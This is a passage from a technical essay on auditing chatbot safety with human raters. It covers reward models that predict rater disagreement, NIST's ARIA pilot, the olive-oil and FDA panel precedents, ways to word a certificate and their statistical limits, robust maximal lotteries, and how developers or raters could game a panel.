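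They measured the AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random pair with strong disagreement as more divisive than a random pair without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The original mean-and-variance method scored 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. It also matched raters' preferences only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the training to allow one rater's utilities for the two replies to be correlated, estimating the correlation from the share of ties. They also used ties and the strength of each preference in training. These changes raised the AUROC to 0.615 and 0.582. Another model, which learned to predict the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Scores are more informative here than comparisons because they record the level of each rater's judgement.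 The severe raters' 2s and 1s would appear in the data, but the model still couldn't distinguish a strict standard from a strict use of the scale.

An AUROC of 0.648 is useful but modest. In HelpSteer2, about 15% of pairs had strong disagreement. If the model's scores for pairs with and without strong disagreement follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor who reads the 12% of pairs the model ranks most divisive would find only about 23% of the strong disagreements. The auditor would find strong disagreement in 29% of the pairs read, compared with 15% in a random sample.

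Many of those disagreements would not concern safety. In samples that the researchers examined by hand, reply length played a part in 38% of MultiPref disagreements and 44% of HelpSteer2 disagreements. Refusals on safety grounds played a part in 16% of the MultiPref disagreements and none of the HelpSteer2 ones. The model can still help a reader find safety problems. When the researchers ranked the prompts in WildBench, a test built from real requests to chatbots, 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts involved a choice between complying and refusing. But it is hard to say how much the ranking helped without the same count for a random sample of prompts.

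*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer type of model whose predicted distributions can have several peaks, as one would expect when raters fall into opposed camps. Among the HelpSteer2 pairs on which raters disagreed, the predictions had several peaks more often where raters were more divided. This is encouraging, but each reply has only three to five scores, so a "camp" in the human data may be one person.

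### Modelling each rater

If a dataset records who gave each rating, a model can learn individual raters' habits and outlooks. *Jury Learning* (2022) does this by adapting a method from film recommendation systems. Its network combines representations of the text, the rater and each demographic group the rater belongs to, then predicts the score that person would give. The training data consist of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280.

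The user then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws twelve matching raters from the dataset, predicts their scores for a new comment and takes the mean. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their means as the verdict. Using the median limits the effect of large errors about a few jurors, but does not protect against an error that affects most of them. For yes-or-no judgements, the software uses each jury's majority vote instead of a mean.

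The method requires someone to choose openly whose judgement counts, whereas pooling leaves that choice to the recruitment process. But the method's measure of certainty is easy to misread. The software can report that 85% of juries call a comment toxic even when almost a third of people disagree. If two thirds of people find a comment toxic, about 82% of randomly drawn juries of twelve will have a majority for "toxic".

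Simulating more juries also doesn't add people to the data. If the data contain twelve survivors of a suicide attempt, the software can reuse them in a thousand juries, but the auditor still has only twelve survivors' opinions. If raters' tendencies make up 0.16 of the variance in ratings, the formula for the variance of an average gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.23 standard deviations from those tendencies alone.

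A latent-variable model doesn't need demographic labels. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced a version that infers a rater's outlook from a few of their choices. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), an encoder turns several of a person's labelled pairs into a bell curve over a hidden vector *z*. During training, the model draws a *z* from that curve, and a decoder uses it and a new reply to predict the reply's reward for that person. The chance of each choice, given *z*, follows the Bradley-Terry formula. An auditor could ask new raters for a few comparisons and estimate how they would judge the rest, but *z* is a list of numbers that doesn't explain why a rater objects.

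Training the encoder requires a record of which choices came from the same person, so it can't be trained on the auditor's file. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) names this as a limitation and proposes an alternative that works with anonymous data and can adapt to a new user from any number of answers.

### Ensembles that match the split of opinion

Another approach represents the population with a handful of reward models, without trying to identify individual raters. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes a fixed number of hidden subpopulations, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and lets their weights change with the prompt. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that its reward models correspond to real groups. It requires only pairwise calibration, which means that if 70% of raters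 prefer reply A to reply B, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the predicted and true shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/*ε* can reduce this error to *ε*, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so they add reward models one at a time, training each on the gap left by the earlier ones. On held-out prompts from four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single model that always predicts a clear winner could achieve.

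That baseline is easy to beat. Predicting an even split for every pair gives a lower error than the best possible single model whenever the average majority share is below 0.75, and the published averages are 0.63 for MultiPref and 0.74 for HelpSteer2. On both datasets, two reward models that always contradicted each other would also have beaten the baseline. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which already predicts shares between 0 and 1, would be a better benchmark.

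The measured error also includes noise from small panels. If the true split is 70–30 and four people judge each pair, even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4, or 0.0525. Halpern and colleagues show that this extra error is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't affect which one is best. But because of it, an auditor can't take the raw error as a measure of accuracy.

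An ensemble of reward models can match every split in the ratings even if none of its members resembles a real person. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove the models that disagree most with the population with a limited loss of calibration. This is useful to a developer who worries about extremists, but a removed model might be the only one that reflects how survivors judge a careless reply.

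### Predictions for held-out ratings and new raters

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest recent comparison of such predictions, the 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, in which 15 teams competed. Teams predicted both the distribution of labels for each text and the label each rater gave. The raters judged irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same, and whether one statement follows from another, and none of the tasks involved chatbot safety.

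| Task | Raters in the pool | Best system's error on individual ratings | Error from always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | 15.6% of the scale | 23.9% of the scale |
| Same meaning, −5 to 5 | 4 | 8.0% of the scale | 36.2% of the scale |
| Whether a statement follows | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

The best systems predicted four familiar raters well, but they also had those raters' written explanations, which the auditor's file lacks. With hundreds of raters the gains were smaller, and for irony only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common label. The auditor's 250 raters gave 20 ratings each, fewer than the average of 37 per rater in the sarcasm data, so even if the file identified the raters, a model would have little data on each to learn from.

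For the distribution of irony labels, the best system's average distance was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that predicts the same distribution every time. With two labels, this distance is twice the error in the predicted share, so the errors were about 21 and 26 percentage points. Much of the remaining error may come from the small panels, which averaged five raters per text. If 30% of people would call a text ironic, the share in a random panel of five differs from 30% by 17 points on average, so even a correct prediction would appear to be off by that much.

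The three leading systems all predicted individual raters' labels first and then combined them into a distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, in which a language model sees ten of a rater's past labels before predicting the next. The winning team found that such examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. But every rater in the test also appeared in the training data, so, as Leonardelli and colleagues point out, the competition didn't measure how well the systems predict new people's ratings.

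*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about a rater helps a model predict that person's ratings. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five tasks, one of which used 350 chatbot conversations that 104 people had rated for safety. The model saw either the text alone or the text with the rater's identity number, demographics (age, gender, race and education), or both. When the model was tested on new texts but with raters it had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions slightly and the identity number improved them much more. With new raters, neither improved on the text alone.

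Orlikowski and colleagues traced the slight benefit of demographics mainly to raters with a unique combination of traits, whom the model could identify individually from their description. The model had learned how particular people rate, and almost nothing that carried over to others of the same age or race. Larger models might do better, but an auditor would need to see that shown on raters who weren't in the training data, because a certificate for the public is mostly a claim about people the model wasn't trained on.

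### Three uses in an audit

**Flagging outputs for review** is the least demanding use of a model, because a false alarm wastes only a reader's time. The auditor should rank outputs by low predicted scores as well as by spread, since a reply that everyone rates equally low has no spread. To validate the ranking, several people should rate a random sample of outputs, including some that the model didn't flag. The auditor can then calculate what share of the harmful or divisive outputs the model would have flagged. If reviewers find nothing dangerous in 300 randomly chosen unflagged replies, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged replies are dangerous, assuming the reviewers can recognise the danger. A model trained on ratings from people who never noticed a missing crisis line won't flag its absence either.

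**Estimating a group's response** requires new members of that group to rate new outputs from the current version of the system. Suppose a model predicts that survivors of a suicide attempt would rate the chatbot's 500 answers 4.1 on average. The auditor recruits 60 survivors who were not in the training data and has them rate a random sample of the answers. The model predicted an average of 4.0 for that sample, but the survivors' average is 3.6. The auditor should lower the overall estimate by 0.4, to 3.7. The margin of error depends mainly on the 60 people and the answers they rated, and more predictions can't reduce it below what those ratings allow.

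If the claim is about the share of people who object, the auditor also has to check the predicted shares. Across answers where the model predicts that 10% of survivors will object, about 10% of survivors' judgements should be objections. Checking this to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 independent judgements. That requires more than 60 survivors unless each survivor's judgements are nearly independent from one answer to the next. A correct average doesn't guarantee correct shares, because a model can overstate objections to harmless answers and understate objections to dangerous ones.

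**Serving as evidence for a pass** is the most demanding use, because the model's errors carry over into the certificate. The model needs the same validation as for group estimates, and the remaining uncertainty must be smaller than the distance to the pass mark. The auditor must also know whether the developer used the same model, or a similar one, to train the chatbot. Training steers a chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly, including some it overrates, and the model will overrate them again if the auditor uses it to score the finished chatbot. Low-quantile scoring has the same weakness, since Siththaranjan and colleagues propose it as a training target.

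No study described here shows a model predicting new raters' safety judgements accurately enough to replace them. Even if a model accurately predicted the distribution for known groups, a guarantee about the worst hidden group would need a separate argument. The decisive ratings should therefore come from people, although auditors can use a model to help choose which answers those people see. Suppose the model flags 50 of the 500 answers, and raters object to 20% of the flagged answers but only 2% of the others. If each part receives half the ratings, the raw objection rate is 11%, which could fail a chatbot that meets the standard. The auditor has to weight the two parts by their real sizes, which gives 3.8%.

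## What certification rules ask for, and how to word and test a certificate

If the decisive ratings have to come from people, it matters what AI testing rules require of them. The EU's AI Act doesn't set the size or make-up of a rating panel, or a minimum level of agreement among raters. Other rules cover methods in more detail, but the most precise requirements for human judges come from fields outside AI, such as olive oil grading.

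### Laws on testing and auditing

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Article 10 requires testing data to be sufficiently representative, including of the people the provider intends to use the system on, and lists annotation and labelling among the practices a provider must manage. But the Act has no specific rule against collecting requests from a wide range of users and then having five similar people judge all the replies.

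A code of practice sets out duties for the most capable general-purpose models in more detail. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the code's list of tendencies to assess, which includes hallucination, discriminatory bias and misalignment with human intent or values. An answer key can settle many questions about hallucination. But people have to judge whether a reply is discriminatory or fits human values, and the list doesn't specify which people.

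Public benchmarks don't fill the gap. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the code's list, after checking the model against a sample that human experts had classified. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself.

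California's SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which must have appropriate expertise, and takes effect on 1 January, according to a State Senate press release. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that a companion law on registering AI auditors passed in September 2026. Such rules can keep out unqualified auditors, but they don't settle whose ratings should count, because a qualified auditor can still rely on a poorly chosen rating panel.

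### NIST's pilot with human judges

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement standards agency, has tested a more detailed approach in its ARIA programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025) that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs or give accurate travel advice. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues state in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) that the programme is "not for reporting, oversight or certification purposes".

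Seven trained annotators judged the conversations. Amironesei writes in *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* that the process "seeks to account for assessor subjectivity", and describes training, feedback, calibration and a second review. The pilot's tables (NIST, 2025) show how much the outcome depends on such steps. Four annotators made 964 judgements about risk. One question was whether the application had broken its restrictions. Before calibration, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. In the other 223 cases, an earlier answer had made the question unnecessary or impossible to decide.

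Violations make up 29% of the definite answers, or 19% of all 964 judgements. The calibrated counts are 49 yes and 218 no, a violation rate of 18%. The calibrated set may cover different conversations, so the fall from 29% to 18% doesn't measure the effect of calibration. But if a certificate allowed a violation rate of up to 25%, the verdict would depend on which counts the auditor used. The tables give the number of annotators and judgements in each category, but no agreement statistic.

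The pilot also shows that a score can include a safeguard and still hide a problem. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combined the annotators' judgements with questionnaires from 51 red teamers, who tried to make the applications misbehave, and 19 field testers, who used them normally. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 10 the riskiest. An application's overall score is the highest of its scores for scripted tests, red teaming and field testing. The meal planner scored 6.30 in scripted tests, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, so its overall score is 6.30. Averaging the three would have given 4.16 and made the poor result in the scripted tests harder to see.

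However, NIST takes this maximum only after pooling the individual answers. The field testers' score for the meal planner is the median of five question scores: 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59. The 3.33 is for the question about whether the application gave information that conflicted with the tester's dietary restrictions. If that score had been 10, the median would still have been 2.03. Someone with a nut allergy would want NIST to take the maximum of the question scores too.

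Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the models because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. Accounting for it matters even more when a score is compared with a pass mark. Their paper and NIST's report both leave the treatment of uncertainty to future work.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and generalised accuracy

A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), addresses one part of that uncertainty. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions the set could have contained.

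Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 83 right and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 83% with no margin of error, because its answers to all 100 questions are known. Its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy on questions of that kind, is estimated at 83%, with a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points either way, because the 100 questions are only a sample. A clear difference between two systems on a benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they differ on questions of that kind in general.

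Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model looks like this:

ln[P(right) / P(wrong)] = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. It separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, gives the example of two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the language models were more consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. On logical fallacies, the reverse was true. Similarly, a chatbot that serves distressed users could fail the same few requests every time or fail unpredictably on many. The first problem is easier for a developer to fix, but the average is the same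 in both cases.

These two sources of variation don't include the rater, because the three benchmarks in the report have answer keys. An auditor could add the severity of a randomly drawn rater to the formula, as in the many-facet Rasch model, and apply NIST's distinction to both answers and raters. A certificate would then have to specify whether it covers these answers or similar ones, and these raters or people like them. The same 5,000 ratings support all four versions, but with different margins of error.

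### Olive oil and medical images

EU law relies on human panels to grade olive oil, using the tasting method of the International Olive Council. Regulation 2568/91 set out the rules for three decades, until two regulations replaced it in 2022. A panel of eight to twelve trained tasters scores the intensity of defects, such as rancidity, and of the fruity flavour. An oil is extra virgin only if it passes chemical tests and its median score is zero for defects and above zero for fruitiness.

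The method directly limits disagreement among tasters. For the attributes that decide the grade, the robust coefficient of variation, which measures the spread among tasters as a percentage of the median, must not exceed 20%. This checks the measurement, since an inspector can learn little about the oil from widely scattered scores. But it doesn't protect a minority when the median is zero, because the spread can't be expressed as a percentage of zero. With eight tasters, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth scores, so an oil can qualify as extra virgin even if three of the eight taste a defect.

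If the panel doesn't confirm the grade on the label, the interested party can ask for two more panels, and the label stands if both confirm it. If each panel independently makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, a sound oil loses its grade only 1.9% of the time, but a defective oil keeps it 10.9% of the time. This trade-off is reasonable when a mistake only means worse-tasting food. An auditor of a crisis chatbot might instead require that two panels both pass it, which would cut wrong passes to 1% and raise wrong fails to 19%.

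The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles disagreement differently in its guidance on software that helps radiologists find abnormalities in medical images. It recommends multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several radiologists read the same images with and without the software. The analysis treats both readers and cases as sources of variance, so that the result can apply to radiologists and patients outside the study.

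Suppose five radiologists improve by 6, 5, 4, 1 and −1 percentage points when they use the software. The average gain is 3 points. Even with thousands of images per radiologist, the 95% interval for radiologists in general runs from about −0.6 to 6.6, so the study hasn't shown that the software helps radiologists in general. A rule that required the radiologists to agree might have led the manufacturer to retrain or replace the one who got worse. The FDA's approach keeps that radiologist in the data and widens the interval.

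Both precedents have known answers to draw on, which the auditor lacks. Researchers can check a radiologist's reading against a biopsy, and olive-oil tasters train on reference samples with known defects. A limit on disagreement would suit questions with a right answer. Where people can honestly disagree, the FDA's approach is better, because a limit would encourage the auditor to remove raters who dissent.

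### Five ways to word a certificate

An auditor can combine the five designs below.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named population and pooling rule | The average, or the share of objections, in that population meets the limit | How unevenly the objections fall |
| Limit for each recorded group | Each listed group meets the limit | Groups that nobody recorded, and combinations of recorded traits |
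| Worst-case limit for all groups above a minimum size | Any such group meets the limit, whether or not anyone recorded it | Smaller groups |
| Published distribution | Readers can apply their own rule | Whether the system is acceptable |
| Referral of contested outputs | Someone examines every sampled answer that draws enough objections | Answers outside the sample, and harms the raters miss |

Naming the population and the rule takes almost no effort and prevents the most misunderstanding. Instead of "acceptable to human raters", a certificate could read: "Three hundred adults, chosen at random from the service's users, each judged one randomly chosen answer that version 3.2 gave in February. None found the answer unacceptable. With 95% confidence, users would object to fewer than about 1% of such answers." The auditor should fix the rule and the limit before collecting any ratings, and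 the certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model.

An auditor could publish the distribution of objections, for instance how many answers drew none, one, or more. A hospital and a games company could then draw different conclusions from the same audit. But publishing the distribution doesn't by itself mean the system has passed, and a buyer who sees only a chart may still rely on the average.

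Referral works well for disagreements that more ratings can't settle, but the auditor has to choose how many objections trigger it. Suppose ten people rate each answer and a fifth of the population sees harm in a particular one. A rule that refers any answer with at least one objection catches it 89% of the time, and a rule that requires two catches it 62% of the time. Now suppose raters tick the wrong box 2% of the time and the chatbot's 500 answers are all sound. The one-objection rule would send about 91 answers to reviewers, and the two-objection rule about 8. A small team of clinicians could read 91 answers with care, so an auditor of a crisis chatbot should probably choose the one-objection rule.

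### What 300 ratings without an objection show

The 1% in the sample certificate is an upper limit on the true rate of objections, *p*. The chance that 300 independent ratings contain no objections is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. An auditor who finds no objections in 300 ratings can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. With no objections in *n* ratings, the 95% limit is close to 3/*n*.

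Suppose that 30 of the 300 raters have been through a crisis. None of them objected either, but the limit for their group is about 3/30, or 10%. The auditor can't certify a 1% limit for them, because the other 270 ratings contain no information about their views. A 1% limit for this group requires 299 ratings from its members, and ten such groups require about 3,000. If all ten limits have to hold together with 95% confidence, a simple correction for the number of groups raises the requirement to 528 ratings per group.

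Recording the group added little in this case. By the hidden-group bound, an overall rate of at most 1% already implies a rate of at most 10% in any tenth of the population, including groups the auditor never thought of. Recording traits helps much more when some raters object. Suppose the 300 ratings contain nine objections, one of them from the 30 people who had been through a crisis. The overall rate could then be as high as about 5%, so the rate in a hidden tenth could be as high as about 52%. For the recorded group the limit is about 15%, because the auditor can see that only one of the objections came from it.

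The same reasoning applies to topics. If a tenth of users' requests concern medication, raters could object to 10% of the answers about medication even though the overall objection rate is 1%. An auditor worried about a particular topic should therefore sample more answers on that topic and more of the raters most likely to notice a problem.

### Robust lotteries

Another way to protect groups comes from research on comparing language models. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability of being chosen, set so that no rival model beats the randomly chosen one more than half the time on average. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a lottery can neglect a group and proposes a robust version.

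In their example, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users compare three models. The table gives the share of each group that prefers the first model in each pair.

| | Model 1 over 2 | Model 2 over 3 | Model 1 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Spanish speakers | 80% | 80% | 20% |

English speakers clearly prefer model 1. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. If English speakers make up slightly more than half of the pool, model 1 wins every pooled comparison, and the maximal lottery always picks it. If they make up slightly less than half, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each. A tiny change in who voted therefore moves about half of the probability from model 1 to model 3.

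The robust lottery looks for the best guarantee across a range of possible mixtures of groups. When that range includes every mixture, the guarantee has to hold within each group. Always picking model 1 guarantees only 20%, because 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3. Here the best lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. Against model 3, it wins among Spanish speakers with probability

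⅔ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.4

No opponent does better against it in either group, so the guarantee rises from 20% to 40%. The guarantee can never exceed 50%, because an opponent could always use the same lottery and tie.

Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to votes from LMArena (called Arena in earlier sections), grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust one spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and had a higher guarantee for the worst-off language group. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two different language groups drawn at random preferred opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. In tests on held-out votes from both LMArena and HUMAINE, robust lotteries improved results for the worst-off groups and modestly worsened them for the best-off.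 The method doesn't depend on which models are current, though developers have since released stronger ones.

The method also resists the trick described earlier, in which a developer enters a weaker version of its own product to help the stronger one. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding an inferior copy of a model doesn't change the probability of choosing any model other than the original and its copies.

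However, an auditor can't turn these results into a pass, because a lottery only compares models with one another, and all of them could be dangerous. Its guarantee also applies to the random choice, not to any single model. A company that installs model 1 gives its Spanish-speaking users the 20% guarantee, even though model 1 has most of the probability. A buyer could use the lottery to draw up a shortlist, or a service could offer several models. For a certificate, the auditor could replace the rival models with a fixed reference system of known quality and require the chatbot to match or beat it in every group.

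### Lenient panels and strategic raters

A developer who chooses the raters can influence the verdict without changing any ratings. Suppose a chatbot's true average is 3.9 and the pass mark is 4. The developer hires five raters who each score 1,000 different answers, with the same variances as in the earlier example and a standard deviation of one point. The panel's average will be above 4 about 29% of the time. If the developer tries ten such panels and submits the best result, the chance of a pass is about 97%. If each of the ten panels instead has 250 raters who score 20 answers each, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

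A developer could still fill a large panel with lenient raters, so the auditor should draw the panel, and the developer should have to report every panel that rated the same version. Screening raters for "quality" needs the same control, because a developer could remove strict raters by using a test question whose official answer is lenient.

Raters can manipulate a result too if they care who wins. Suppose 60% of raters honestly rank chatbots A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over A over C. Under the Borda count, each chatbot gets two points for a first place and one for a second. A averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 points, B averages 1.4, and A wins. Now the 40% claim to prefer C to A. They still put B first, but A drops to last place on their lists:

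| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rankings | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 | A |
| The 40% put A last | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| The 60% respond by putting B last | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A |

B wins in the second row even though 60% of raters still prefer A to B. Since a Bradley-Terry fit orders options by Borda count, voters on a leaderboard could get the same result by choosing C whenever they see it beside A. The false rankings match the honest ones in the earlier three-chatbot example, so an auditor can't detect the manipulation from the rankings alone. In the third row, both camps misreport, and C finishes ahead of B even though every rater thinks C is the worst.

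No ranking rule removes this problem completely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that when any of three or more options can win, every rule that picks a single winner from rankings either gives one voter all the power or sometimes lets a voter gain by submitting a false ranking. Hired raters usually have little reason to lie, and hiding the names of the systems makes lying harder for those who do. Yes-or-no questions also help. A rater who considers an answer slightly below standard can pull down an average by scoring it 1 instead of 3, but on a yes-or-no question an honest "no" already counts against the answer as much as possible.

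### What stricter certificates cost

The zero-objection test is cheap, but it fails many good systems. Suppose the limit is 1% and the chatbot's true objection rate is 0.5%, so it deserves to pass. The chance of getting 300 ratings without an objection is only 22%. A larger sample lets the auditor tolerate a few objections and still keep the chance of passing a chatbot with a true rate of 1% at or below 5%:

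| Independent ratings | Objections allowed | Chance that a chatbot with a rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

The auditor needs ten times as many ratings mainly to be fair to the developer. Testing each group separately makes a good system more likely to fail. If it has a 5% chance of failing in each of ten groups and the results are independent, it has a 40% chance of failing in at least one. Small developers would find such a standard hardest to afford, and some would leave the market or avoid certification where it is voluntary.

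Limits for recorded groups also require personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data on health, ethnic origin and political opinions, and normally requires explicit consent or another specific justification. Removing names isn't enough, because a combination of age, ethnicity and medical history can identify one person in a panel of 250. If a certificate reports that all four members of a small group objected, it reveals how each of them voted. The auditor can reduce this risk by having a separate organisation hold the trait data and release totals only for groups above a certain size. A worst-case limit requires no trait data, but it is useful only if the overall objection rate is very low.

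The minimum group size determines who can block a certificate. Suppose a rule limits objections to 10% in any group that makes up at least 1% of the population. The overall objection rate then has to be 0.1% or lower, and showing that takes about 3,000 ratings with no objections. If 1% of people object to any chatbot that discusses suicide, no chatbot that does so can pass, however much it helps everyone else. A developer's safest response would be to make the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, and the users who wanted to talk about it would have no say in that decision.

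Two groups can also make opposite demands. If 15% of survivors object to a direct question about suicide and 15% of clinicians object to a reply without one, no single reply can meet a 10% limit on objections in both groups. The auditor could give one group's objections priority and state the reason, such as good evidence that asking saves lives. Or the developer could let the chatbot adapt its replies to the user, and the auditor could test whether each group accepts the replies its own members would receive.
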